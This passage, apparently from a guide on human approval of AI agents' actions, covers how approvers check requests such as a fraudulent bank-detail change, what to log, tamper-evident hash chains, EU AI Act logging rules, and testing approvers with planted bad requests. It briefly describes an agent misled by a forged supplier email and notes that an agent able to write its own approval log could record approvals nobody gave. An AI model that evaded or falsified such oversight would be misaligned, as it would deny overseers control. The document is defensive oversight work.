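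One group had to say what the AI assumed when it chose a step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

People who were asked about assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those asked the what-if question, a statistically significant but small difference (Cramér's V = 0.19). However, neither group differed significantly from the people who only clicked "Proceed", and that comparison matters most to a company deciding whether to ask anything. The abstract's claim that the question about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" therefore sounds stronger than the evidence from that comparison.

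In the paper's more elaborate statistical model, the question about assumptions is associated with less accurate feedback than no question, the opposite of the raw averages. The model also reverses the raw finding about which tasks people did better on, so the researchers may have coded right and wrong answers backwards. If they did, the case for the question would be stronger than the simple comparisons suggest, but the published results don't settle whether the question helps.

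Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, although it did worse. A company that chose questions by asking approvers which they liked could easily choose the wrong one.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking "what assumption does this approval rest on?" at high-stakes moments, but an approver can answer that in general terms without opening anything. When a request involves a supplier's bank details, a better question would be "Who at the supplier confirmed this, and where did you find their number?" An approver who hadn't checked would have to make up a lie to answer it, whereas a box marked "I have reviewed this request" takes only a click.

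### Explanations that help and explanations that mislead

According to *AI Watchdog*, an AI's explanations can make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. Designers often hope explanations will help people spot the AI's mistakes, but across five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced misplaced reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working out the answer alone.

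A request is more useful when the approver can easily check the reasons it gives. If it says only "This is the lowest of three offers", she has to find the offers and compare them herself to check the claim. A small table of the three prices, each linked to the supplier's quotation, lets her check it in seconds. A well-written paragraph about the agent's careful search for value would add nothing she could check, and might make her less inclined to check the offers.

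### When refusing takes more work than approving

A checkpoint can discourage refusals without forbidding them. Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends the next step in a case to immigration officials. The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the training material through freedom of information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have more time to change a rejection than an acceptance.

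The Home Office described its process in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling on how much of this material the department had to publish. It said that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones. It also said that accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, because an official still has to enter it in another system. The Home Office stressed that the tool suggests which cases to work on and does not recommend granting or refusing applications.

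None of this contradicts the report that officials have to explain only their rejections. Accepting does involve an extra step, but it comes after the official has already agreed with the tool. The absence of targets for rejections also matters less if officials have a backlog, because accepting is still quicker. The ICO let the remaining redactions stand, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret, not whether the tool's design encouraged acceptance. Without acceptance rates or a review of the cases, outsiders can't tell how much the unequal effort changes officials' decisions.

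An experiment suggests that what approvers have to do before signing can change their decisions somewhat. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emission figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Half only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to supply the correct one.

The people with the extra work let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, though this difference disappeared in a fuller analysis. Extra work may therefore discourage hasty rejections as well as justified ones.

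This trade would be worse for the purchasing agent's company. More than half of the figures that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong, and they counted both kinds of mistake equally. But approvers see few bad requests, and missing one usually does far more harm than questioning a good one.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking people for a reason when they agree as well as when they disagree. Someone approving 400 toner orders a day would mostly write "looks fine". A company could ask for a short reason for either decision on consequential actions and for none on routine ones. It should also compare the total effort of approving and refusing. Requiring a reason for both doesn't make the effort equal if approving otherwise takes one click, while refusing means filling out a form and talking to an annoyed manager.

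### Who should approve

The approver has to know enough to recognize a bad request. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had mistyped a number, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognize. Similarly, an office assistant can spot an extra zero in an order, but recognizing a fraudulent change of bank details requires knowing how such frauds work.

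Participants who were skeptical of AI also caught more errors, but they rejected more correct figures too. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth made no real difference. A bonus that small is weak evidence about pay at work, but the result suggests that paying people doesn't enable them to catch errors they don't understand.

The approver also needs the authority to refuse, change or stop the action. She might cut an order from 400 boxes to 40, so the agent doesn't have to guess what she objected to. She might also pause the agent if it sends three suspicious changes in a morning. She must keep this authority even when others disagree with her, unlike the acting chair in the case of the humanities grants.

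Finally, the approver should have nothing to gain from saying yes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating the overseer from anyone who benefits when the action goes ahead, and dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. At Northgate's customer, the buyer waiting for a delivery of paper should not approve the change, because he wants the supplier paid quickly. But he may know Northgate's staff better than anyone else at his company, so he can tell the approver whom to call.

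When somebody uses a coding agent alone, the person who wants the task finished also approves each step, so the two roles cannot be separated. For a rare and dangerous step, such as deleting a live database, the software could send the approval request to a colleague instead.

### When a second approver helps

Suppose two approvers each catch 60% of the bad changes, and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%. But each may relax because the other will also look. If that lowers each one's catch rate to 35%, the company is paying two approvers to catch 58% of the bad changes, slightly less than one careful approver would catch alone.

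If two approvers read the same summary, their mistakes are probably related. Both would believe that Northgate had moved banks. The second approver may also see the first one's name and treat it as evidence, as a radiologist treats the AI's suggestion. The first may approve more freely because someone else will decide after her.

A second approver helps most when the two approvers do different checks and neither sees the other's answer before giving their own. One could phone the supplier, while the other compares the new account with the company's past payments. They could then discuss any disagreement. A second approver also protects against dishonesty, because an employee who wanted to send a payment to her own account would need a colleague's help. A second approver is worthwhile for changes to bank details and for large payments, but probably not for small purchases such as toner.

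### The person who takes the blame

An approver who lacks the knowledge, information or power to stop a bad action is still recorded as having approved it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, people in this position take the moral and legal blame. This protects the technology and the organization behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

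One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling, and they received much of the blame. An approver who reads "Northgate has moved banks" is in a similar position, because the message reports what the agent concluded rather than what happened at the supplier.

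An approver who had the email, the warning and enough time, but clicked without looking, deserves some of the blame. Elish's argument is strongest when the approver had no real chance to prevent the harm. Before blaming her, a company should therefore check what was on her screen, how many other requests she had that day, and what had happened when she refused requests in the past.

Protecting the approver's right to refuse would answer part of the objection, because it would give her some of the control her signature implies. If a manager wants to overrule her, he should issue the approval in his own name and give a reason, instead of pressing her to change her answer. The company should not count refusals or the delays they cause against her in her performance review. She should not be penalized for a mistaken refusal if she had a sensible reason, since occasional mistaken refusals are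 normal at any checkpoint. She also needs someone outside her manager's team to go to if he ignores these rules.

Such protection would not help an approver who cannot tell good requests from bad ones. It also shouldn't cover someone who refuses every request to stay out of trouble, because that would slow the agent down without adding any judgment.

### The Northgate request, from start to finish

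The approver opens the request on Tuesday morning. The screen shows her everything in the table, but not yet the agent's summary or recommendation. She notes that the payment leaves on Friday, so she has three days.

The approver opens the original email and sees the misspelled address. This makes her suspicious but does not prove fraud, because companies do change their email addresses. The screen prompts her to enter who at the supplier confirmed the change and where she found that person's number, but the request contains neither answer.

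If the letter is fake, the forger will answer the phone number it gives. The number in the supplier record is safer, but the agent can edit that record and might have updated the number last week after a similar email. The approver instead calls the number in the contract Northgate signed two years ago. Northgate's bookkeeper tells her the company has not changed banks.

The agent states in its summary that Northgate has moved, but she sees the summary only after recording her answer. She refuses the change and gives the bookkeeper's denial as her reason. She also stops the agent from acting on messages from that address and warns the other approver, who might otherwise receive the same request in a different form. The review takes eight minutes, and Friday's payment goes to the old account.

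If the bookkeeper had confirmed the change, the approver would have asked him to read out the new account number and typed it in herself, so that the software could compare it with the one in the request. The second approver would then have checked the change herself, without seeing the first approver's answer. If nobody at Northgate had answered the phone by Friday, the approver would have held the payment. If Northgate had called to complain about the delay, the finance manager, who had made the rule about phoning, would have taken the call.

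## What to record about each approval

If a log records only the approver's name, her decision and when she made it, her eight minutes on the Northgate request look the same as a one-second click. A fuller record helps the company tell them apart when something goes wrong, and protects a careful approver from undeserved blame.

Suppose a month later the agent asks to change the bank details of another supplier, Alder Cleaning. This change is genuine, and Jane Marsh, one of the two approvers, approves it. The table shows what a bare log and a full one would contain.

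| Field | Bare entry | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Request 20817 | In Alder's supplier record, replace the account ending 3305 with one ending 7748 |
| On the screen | Not recorded | Saved copy of the request, with each text labeled as the agent's, the supplier's or a program's |
| Sources opened | Not recorded | Alder's email at 10:13, its contract at 10:15 |
| Times | Answered 10:21 | Opened 10:12, answered 10:21 |
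| Approver | J. Marsh | J. Marsh, logged in with her security key, authorized to change supplier records |
| Answer and reason | Approved | Approved. "Rang the number in the contract. Ruth in accounts read out the new account number." |
| Changes asked for | Not recorded | Marsh removed a second change, to Alder's phone number |
| Load | Not recorded | Her 14th request that day |
| Action carried out | Not recorded | Same as approved, at 11:05, after the second approver agreed |

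### What each field can and cannot prove

The log should store the tool call itself, because a summary can leave out part of it. Software can then compare the approved call with the one that ran. If the money went to an account Marsh never saw, the fault lies with the agent or the checkpoint, not with her. Identical calls can still have different effects if someone edits a script after the approver has agreed to run it, so the log should also save the script.

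A saved copy of the screen is better than a link, because the page behind a link can change, though even a saved copy shows only what the approver could have read. The officials who cancelled the humanities grants worked from a shared spreadsheet that several people could edit. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the government left this spreadsheet out of the records it first gave the court, along with email attachments that the final approvals were based on. Labels showing who wrote each text would have helped the acting chair, Michael McDonald, who did not know that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons in his list. Lawyers could later show that it had, because ChatGPT's answers survived in a separate file and Justin Fox of DOGE had pasted them into the list word for word.

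The recorded times and the list of opened sources are better evidence of neglect than of care. If Marsh had answered in four seconds, she could not have phoned anyone. Nine minutes is long enough for a call, but she might have left the window open and spent the time on something else. Even an unopened contract doesn't prove that she didn't read it, since she might have a paper copy.

A name in a log may not identify the person who approved the action, because somebody else can enter it, as DOGE staff did with McDonald's signature. A personal security key makes this harder, though an approver can lend her key to a colleague. The log should also record what the approver was authorized to approve that day, because people change jobs. A single entry cannot show whether she was free to refuse, so the company also has to look at what happened after her refusals.

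Written reasons are easy to mass-produce. The notices cancelling the humanities grants were practically identical, and one version said that the grant "materially fails to comply with the terms and conditions" of its agreement. McMahon found that the cancellations were not based on findings about whether individual grantees had complied. Software can now write a different, plausible reason for every approval, so varied wording is not much better evidence of thought. Marsh's reason is stronger evidence because it contains a fact that was not on her screen, which the company can check by asking Ruth or looking at the phone records.

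An approver's changes can also be good evidence that they read what they approved. Marsh would have had little reason to remove the new phone number unless she had noticed it and realized that a fraudster could use it to intercept the next confirmation call. However, an approver who changes nothing may have had nothing to correct.

Recording how many requests the approver handled that day helps readers interpret the rest of the record. A warning missed on the 14th request reflects more on the approver than one missed on the 300th, which may reflect more on whoever set the size of the queue. But a short queue doesn't prove that she was attentive, and the count leaves out her other work.

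### Why later accounts count for less

After an action causes harm, the people involved know how it turned out, have forgotten details and have a reason to remember events favorably. McDonald testified in January 2026 that he had been the final decision-maker, but ten months earlier he had told DOGE by email that the decision was theirs. Adam Wolfson, who later replaced him, admitted that the email was "hard to reconcile" with McDonald being the final decision-maker.

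Other officials had described events as the email did. The agency's chief information officer told a grantee, "DOGE did indeed cancel your award". The head of its research division wrote that "this was not an agency decision". These messages are persuasive partly because the officials were explaining the situation to others, not defending a decision of their own.

A record isn't reliable just because it was made at the time of the decision. On the evening of the cancellations, the minister in *Carrascalao* signed a statement that he had considered everything, but the court did not accept it. An approver's typed reason has some of the same weakness. It helps that she writes it before she knows the outcome, but she still knows that someone may later judge her by it. Automatically logged times are less prone to this problem.

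### The deleted Signal messages

McDonald, Fox and Fox's colleague Nate Cavanaugh all used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, before the cancellations. The scholarly associations that were suing asked McMahon to penalize the government for losing the messages.

US federal rules allow penalties when a party fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic evidence it should have kept, and the lost evidence can't be replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the court may order what is needed to repair the harm. The court may presume that the lost messages were unfavorable, or even decide the case against the party that lost them, only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. McMahon assumed that the government should have kept the messages, but refused to impose any penalty.

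She found no harm because the associations had already won. They had wanted the messages to show that DOGE controlled the cancellations, and other evidence had proved that. The witnesses also said the messages contained little of importance. Cavanaugh testified that he had used Signal for short updates to DOGE's leaders, some of which survived as emails. Fox said he had used it "to coordinate where we were". McDonald had mostly written to members of the National Council on the Humanities, who had no part in the cancellations.

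These descriptions came from the people whose messages had disappeared, so they are weak evidence of what the messages contained. McMahon herself thought the associations "may well be right" that the messages would have supported them.

McMahon also found no proof of intent. McDonald had said he wanted his communications to be "protected", but testified that he did not know he had to keep personal texts. Fox and Cavanaugh used Signal because others at DOGE did. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), an appeals court had held that negligence is not enough for the heavier penalties. McMahon read that decision to mean that knowingly using automatic deletion does not by itself prove intent. She did criticize the government's record-keeping.

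The surviving records covered most of what a good approval log would contain. Spreadsheets held Fox's question to ChatGPT, ChatGPT's answers, and the final lists of grants to keep and cancel. Emails showed that McDonald objected and then deferred to DOGE. In another email, Fox told him, "We will carry these plans out before the end of the week". On April 3, Fox reported that 1,208 of 1,220 notices to organizations had gone out.

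The associations were fortunate that so many of these exchanges were in email. If they had been only on Signal, the associations would have had a stronger claim that losing the messages harmed them, but much less evidence. They would also still have had to prove intent before the court could presume that the lost messages were unfavorable to the side that deleted them. Someone harmed by an AI agent's action could face the same problem if the approvers discussed it in a chat that deletes itself. A company can avoid this by keeping those discussions inside the approval software.

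### Making alterations visible

A log is less useful if the people it might embarrass can edit it. A hash chain makes edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. Each entry in a hash chain includes the fingerprint of the previous entry. The fingerprints in this example are invented and have four characters, while a widely used kind has 64.

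| Entry | Previous fingerprint | Event | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | 10:12, Marsh opens request 20817 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 7c1e | 10:21, Marsh approves the account ending 7748 | b09a |
| 3 | b09a | 11:05, software enters the account ending 7748 | 42d5 |

Suppose a manager later edits entry 2 to say that Marsh approved an account ending 9026. The fingerprint of entry 2 is now, say, e663, but entry 3 still contains the old one, b09a. A program that recalculates the fingerprints will find the mismatch. If the manager puts e663 into entry 3, the fingerprint of entry 3 changes too, so he has to rewrite every later entry to hide the edit.

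Someone who controls the whole log can do that. The company should therefore send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its accountants, perhaps every hour. If the accountants hold 42d5, the manager cannot rewrite or remove these three entries without the change showing. He can still alter any entries added since the company last sent a fingerprint.

A hash chain cannot correct an entry that was wrong from the start, such as one for which the software saved the wrong screen. It also cannot reveal an action that nobody logged. The company can find such actions only by comparing the log with other records, such as its bank statements. The agent should have no access to the log, because an agent that can write entries could record an approval that nobody gave.

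### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications to the system, and help its maker and users monitor it. This requirement takes effect on the same delayed dates as the Act's oversight rules, starting in December 2027.

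Article 12 of the EU AI Act contains little about approvers. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the identity of the people who verified a match. A company using another kind of high-risk system could probably comply without recording how long a reviewer looked at a case or what she opened.

Makers of high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026), a security vendor's guide, gives the same minimum under Article 26. Six months can be too short. A company that discovers a fraud after seven months may have already deleted the evidence. In the lawsuits over the humanities grants, the government handed over most of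 its documents nine months after the cancellations, although those lawsuits began within weeks, which should have stopped any routine deletion.

The Act does not list the data that most logs should contain, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out. Technical standards could fill this gap, but no ISO standard for such logs was finished as of May 2026, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 takes effect August 2* (2026), a post on a developers' site. The European Union postponed the high-risk rules in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites the late preparation of standards as one reason the rules had become more burdensome than expected. For now, a company has to choose most of the fields itself.

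### How closely to watch the approver

The approval software fills in most of the fields in Marsh's record, so they take her no time, but written reasons do. If a reason adds a minute to each six-minute check, an approver can do about 25 checks a day instead of 30. She will also be tempted to let an AI model write the reasons, and the company would then learn nothing about her from even a good explanation in the log.

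Close monitoring can also change how approvers behave. If a manager ranks them by minutes spent or documents opened, they can leave windows open and click every link, which makes those records useless as evidence. Some may refuse reasonable requests because an approval that goes wrong is easier to trace to them than a delay. The company should therefore use the recorded times to investigate incidents and check whether the queue is too long, but keep them out of performance reviews. Approvers may not trust the company to do this, particularly after an expensive mistake, so it should tell them in advance what it records and who can see it.

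A company can leave out recordings of the approver's whole screen, keystrokes or face. They would intrude much further on her privacy and could capture passwords and private messages. They would also add little, because someone can look straight at a warning without thinking about it. For a routine order of toner, the company can also skip the written reason and record only the proposed action, the answer, the approver's identity, the times and the action carried out.

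It can also delete reading times and other personal details sooner than the rest. Deleting them from an entry in a hash chain would break the chain, so the software should store them separately, with a long random number, and put only a fingerprint of the details and the number combined in the chain. If the fingerprint didn't include the random number, someone could recover a deleted reading time by calculating the fingerprint of every likely value until one matched.

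## Testing approvers with planted bad requests

Jane Marsh's log entry shows that she spent nine minutes on a good request, but not whether she would have caught a bad one. Real bad requests are too rare for the company to find out quickly, and it may never hear about the ones she misses. It can test her by planting bad requests in her ordinary queue. Anthropic did this once with each of its 1,053 testers, and a company can keep doing it with its own approvers for as long as the checkpoint exists.

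### How to run the test

The company first has to write bad requests that look real. The best ones reuse the agent's own mistakes, such as a repeated order or an extra zero, with the supplier and date changed. A careful approver will check other records, so those must be consistent with the planted request. If a planted order repeats yesterday's purchase, for example, that purchase must appear in the list of outstanding orders. If the request is to change a supplier's bank details, the approver may phone the supplier, so the company should ask the supplier's permission beforehand.

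Approving a planted request must not cause it to be carried out. The program that runs the checkpoint can keep a list of planted requests and discard each one whatever the approver answers. In case that fails, the request should also be harmless if carried out, for example because it names a bank account that does not exist. If the tester made the bad request by altering a real order, the original order has to go back into the queue afterwards.

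Software should choose at random which approver gets a planted request and when. A manager might pick a quiet morning, but random tests also fall on busy days and late in a session, so the company can compare results across those conditions.

Testers should set the scoring rules in advance. For example, an approver who cuts an order from 400 boxes to 40 gets credit for catching an extra zero, but refusing a repeated order because the supplier was late last time does not count as noticing the repetition.

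Once the approver's answer is final, the screen shows her that the request was a test and what the error was. The company then uses the results to decide whether to change her training, her workload or the checkpoint.

### False threat images at airports

Airports have tested baggage screeners in much this way for about 25 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the US aviation regulator's plans to introduce software called threat image projection. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. The software also alerts screeners when they have missed a fake item.

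Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. About 3% of bags contained a false threat. The average detection rate rose over the four years and reached about 90% in the third year.

The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. In nearly 1,200 of these covert tests, screeners found 79% of the items. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on the false images had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. An earlier study found a link between image scores and covert test results in one dataset but not in another.

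The image scores can therefore help identify the better screeners, but they probably overstate how many real threats screeners would catch. There is less evidence that the tests improve detection. Scores may have risen because of experience, training or better hiring, or because screeners saw many of the same stored images repeatedly. The study had no comparison group working without the tests.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 X-ray images with projected threats. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. In others, a weapon was somewhere no terrorist would put it, such as on top of a small purse.

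The same researchers measured how much this helps screeners in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025). An item lying at an odd angle to everything around it was easier to spot, but this affected only about one image in six and raised the overall detection rate by about one percentage point. The choice of bag mattered much more, since the detection rate was about 10 points lower without the images of nearly empty bags and trays. A company that plants bad requests should likewise worry more about making them too easy to spot than about small flaws in their appearance.

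Other fields have used the method less systematically. Evans and colleagues used it temporarily with hidden mammograms, and many companies send their employees fake phishing emails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an AI agent's output, but no company seems to have published results from an ongoing program.

### What went wrong at the airports

According to GAO's *TSA Should Ensure Testing Data Are Complete and Fully Used* (2016), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) switched off the false images for long periods on some new X-ray machines because the software was incompatible. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no results. TSA was using the incomplete results to decide which images to replace.

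A test can also cause a false alarm. At Atlanta's airport in 2006, a screener saw what looked like an explosive and flagged it, but the software failed to show that it was a test. Officials closed the checkpoints for two hours, which affected at least 120 flights, according to AviationPros. A company should keep a second list of its planted requests outside the approval software, with somebody on duty who can check it. Otherwise a planted fraudulent request could lead the finance team to freeze a real supplier's payments.

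The people being tested may cheat, or their managers may cheat for them. DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006) found that between August 2003 and May 2004, officials from TSA and its screening contractor tracked undercover testers on foot and by camera, then warned screeners that a tester was coming. DHS Office of Inspector General (2009) said that TSA had also compromised its testing methods on another occasion and had made no effort to report this.

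Tests run by local staff can be too easy even if nobody cheats. When TSA had a contractor repeat its covert tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had when local staff ran them. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers the screeners would not recognize. Someone outside the approvers' department should control the list of planted requests and the results, because the approvers' manager has an interest in a good score.

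### How many tests are enough

Suppose the purchasing agent's two approvers catch 42 of 60 planted requests. Their catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 80%. With so few tests, the company cannot tell whether the approvers miss about 20% of bad requests or more than 40%.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. Approvers who miss 5% of bad requests would still catch all 60 planted ones with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A perfect score therefore rules out miss rates much above 5%, but not 5% itself. Dividing three by the number of tests gives roughly the highest miss rate consistent with a perfect score. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the approvers would have to catch about 300 planted requests in a row.

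The company might also want to know whether a new screen design improves the catch rate. If the rates under the two designs are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of planted requests needed for each design is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Catch rates to tell apart | Planted requests for each design |
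|---|---|
| 15% and 60% | About 15 |
| 60% and 80% | About 80 |
| 60% and 75% | About 150 |
| 60% and 70% | About 350 |

If each approver gets one planted request a day, the 300 tests needed to tell 60% from 75% would take 150 working days, or about seven months. A small company can therefore detect a large improvement but will often miss a modest one. It should switch both approvers between the two designs on random days, because if each used only one design, an apparent difference between the designs could be a difference between the two people. Even with switching, the result might not apply to approvers hired later.

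Judging one approver takes even longer. If she gets one test each workday, she has about 20 results after a month. If she catches 14 of the 20 bad requests, or 70%, the confidence interval for her catch rate would be 48% to 85%. Narrowing it to 65% to 74% at the same catch rate would take 400 tests, or more than a year and a half.

Suppose the company retrains anyone who scores below 60% in a month. An approver whose true catch rate is 70% has an 11% chance of scoring below 60% in any month through bad luck, and about a three in four chance of doing so at least once in a year.

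Buser and colleagues studied the same problem using reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. They recommend at least 0.7 for rough comparisons, and at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

At the European airport, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took an average of 125 images per screener, so 250 images would raise it to 0.82 (1.4/1.7). The average screener saw 345 images in six months, or about 58 a month. Monthly scores based on 58 images would have a reliability of only about 0.5, so roughly half of their variation would be due to chance.

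Screeners' scores also became harder to tell apart as they approached 100%. In the last half-year of the study, 82% of screeners had not seen enough images for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8. Approvers could need more or fewer tests than screeners, depending on how much approvers differ from each other, but 20 will rarely be enough to judge anyone.

### Approvers who refuse too much

Someone who refused every request would catch every planted one. The test therefore has to measure false refusals as well.

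The airport study could not measure how often screeners rejected bags by mistake. Its software counted rejected bags, but many were correctly rejected for things like bottles over the liquid limit. Some checked-baggage systems avoid this problem by showing stored images of whole bags, including harmless ones. This works because those screeners never see the bag itself.

Because approvers work from a screen, a company can plant good requests alongside the bad ones. The good requests should look unusual but have a sound explanation that the approver can find. For example, the agent might order 200 chairs when company records show that a new office opens next month. If an approver refuses 3 of 60 such requests, her false refusal rate on them is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 14%. Her rate will probably be lower on routine orders, which give her less reason to hesitate.

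Two hypothetical approvers each review 57 good orders and three bad ones. One catches 90% of the bad orders but also refuses 40% of the good ones, while the other catches 70% and refuses 3%. On average, the stricter approver stops 0.6 more bad orders but wrongly refuses about 21 more good ones. That many extra refusals isn't justified for toner orders, but it might be for requests involving bank details.

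### What the tests can distort

Planted requests may be easier to catch than real ones. TSA reviews the difficulty of its stored images, replacing those that nearly everyone detects and checking whether those that many people miss are unrealistically hard. A company can do the same, but if it keeps replacing easy tests, its approvers' scores may fall even though they are just as careful. To compare scores over time, it should keep some tests of known difficulty and give them to approvers who have not seen them.

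The mix of tests can also mislead. Suppose approvers catch 90% of extra zeros and 30% of repeated orders. If the company plants equal numbers of both, the overall catch rate is 60%. But if 80% of real errors are repeated orders and the rest are extra zeros, approvers catch only 42% of real errors. The company should report the catch rate for each kind of error separately and weight the overall rate by how often each kind occurs in real requests, although it may have to guess those frequencies.

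Approvers may also learn to recognize the tests. A planted request might name a supplier with no history, or contain phrases the agent never uses. Testers can reduce this risk by editing the agent's real requests and asking a colleague to pick out the fakes. They should also hold back some tests from training. Anthropic did this with its automated check, which Apollo Research retested using attacks Anthropic had never seen. The check caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, so it had learned more than the examples Anthropic was shown.

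Colleagues will sometimes warn each other about a planted fraud, as they should about a real one, so the company should not punish them for it. It can give each test to only one approver and discard the result if a colleague warned her.

Planted requests make bad requests more common. In the approvers' daily queue of 60 chosen orders, two planted ones would raise the share of bad requests from 5% to about 8%. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so the tests may make approvers more alert, which is partly why airports use false images. But the measured catch rate may apply only while the tests continue, so a company that stops testing after three months cannot assume that its approvers will do as well afterwards.

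The tests also take up approvers' attention. Two six-minute reviews use 12 of their 360 minutes a day, leaving time for 58 real orders instead of 60. If the two orders left out are typical of the queue, the tests make up for the loss once they raise the catch rate from 60% to a little over 62%. That seems achievable, but the company would need thousands of tests to confirm such a small change.

Buser and colleagues warn that airport screeners who see threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the software indicates that no false image is present. An approver could similarly relax after learning that a suspicious request was not a test. The screen should therefore not show whether a request is a test until she has finished her checks and answered.

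Testers can plant only the errors they have thought of, and this is the hardest limit to overcome. They can draw on past incidents, near misses and frauds at other companies, and ask outsiders to invent new errors. GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019) urged TSA to base more of its covert tests on its own threat assessments. That is sensible, but such tests still cover only known threats. If the purchasing agent starts making a mistake nobody anticipated, approvers could miss it every time and still have excellent test scores.

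### Telling approvers about the tests

Approvers should know from the start that the company plants bad requests, roughly how often, who sees the results and what consequences may follow. They do not need to know which requests are tests. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew about their monitoring in this way. Secrecy would achieve little, because approvers will learn of the program the first time they miss a test.

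The tests are still a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. The company should not use the results or reading times to set pay, although some airports do reward or penalize screeners for their test scores. If an approver's bonus depended on her catch rate, she would have a reason to look for signs of a test instead of signs of fraud. The company should show each approver her own mistakes in private.

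Individual results should still sometimes have consequences. If an approver catches far fewer bad requests than her colleagues even after 200 tests and some training, leaving her in charge of bank details would be unfair to the people her mistakes could harm. Before moving her to other work, the company should check that her tests were as hard as her colleagues' and her workload was similar, and then let her challenge the result.

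### What to do after a failure

A single missed request is weak evidence about an approver, but it can still justify a short break, which does almost no harm if the miss was bad luck. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotation and retraining as other responses. Which one makes sense depends on the pattern of misses over many tests.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One approver misses an error that others catch | She does not know how to recognize it | Train her on it, then test her with new examples |
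| Misses rise late in the day or on busy days | Too many requests | Cut the queue or add breaks |
| Everyone misses the same kind of error | The screen lacks the fact they need | Add the fact, or have software check for it |
| Approvers refuse good and bad requests about equally often | The approval is a rubber stamp | Close the checkpoint until it works |

European airports often respond to misses with training, whatever the pattern. Under EU rules, many require screeners who fall below a minimum score to take extra training and pass a test before they return to work. This may help a screener who doesn't know what a bomb looks like on an X-ray, but much less if the misses come from tiredness. The agent's approvers can learn in an afternoon to spot repeated orders but still miss them because they have 200 requests to answer before lunch.

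A company that closes a checkpoint must have another way to stop bad requests. If approvers cannot reliably catch false bank details, the agent should no longer be able to change bank details itself. It could still prepare the change, but an employee would have to confirm the details with the supplier and enter them herself. For toner orders, the company might instead replace the checkpoint with a software limit on quantities.

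The company should decide in advance what result would close a checkpoint. For example, it might close one if the whole confidence interval for the catch rate on bank details falls below 50%. If approvers caught 20 of 60, the interval would be about 23% to 46%, and the checkpoint would close. If they caught 25, it would stay open while the company ran more tests. Without such a rule, a manager who dislikes the delay can argue that the last batch of tests was unusually hard.

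Somebody also has to be responsible for acting on the results. According to GAO, in 2016 TSA did not require airports to carry out the recommendations from its covert tests or track whether they had. Ten years later, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that another round of undercover tests had found serious weaknesses in US airport screening, and that TSA had not responded after five months. A company can reduce the risk that results are ignored by naming, before the first test, a person outside the approvers' department who must respond by a fixed date and has the authority to close the checkpoint.

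## How an outsider can audit the checkpoint

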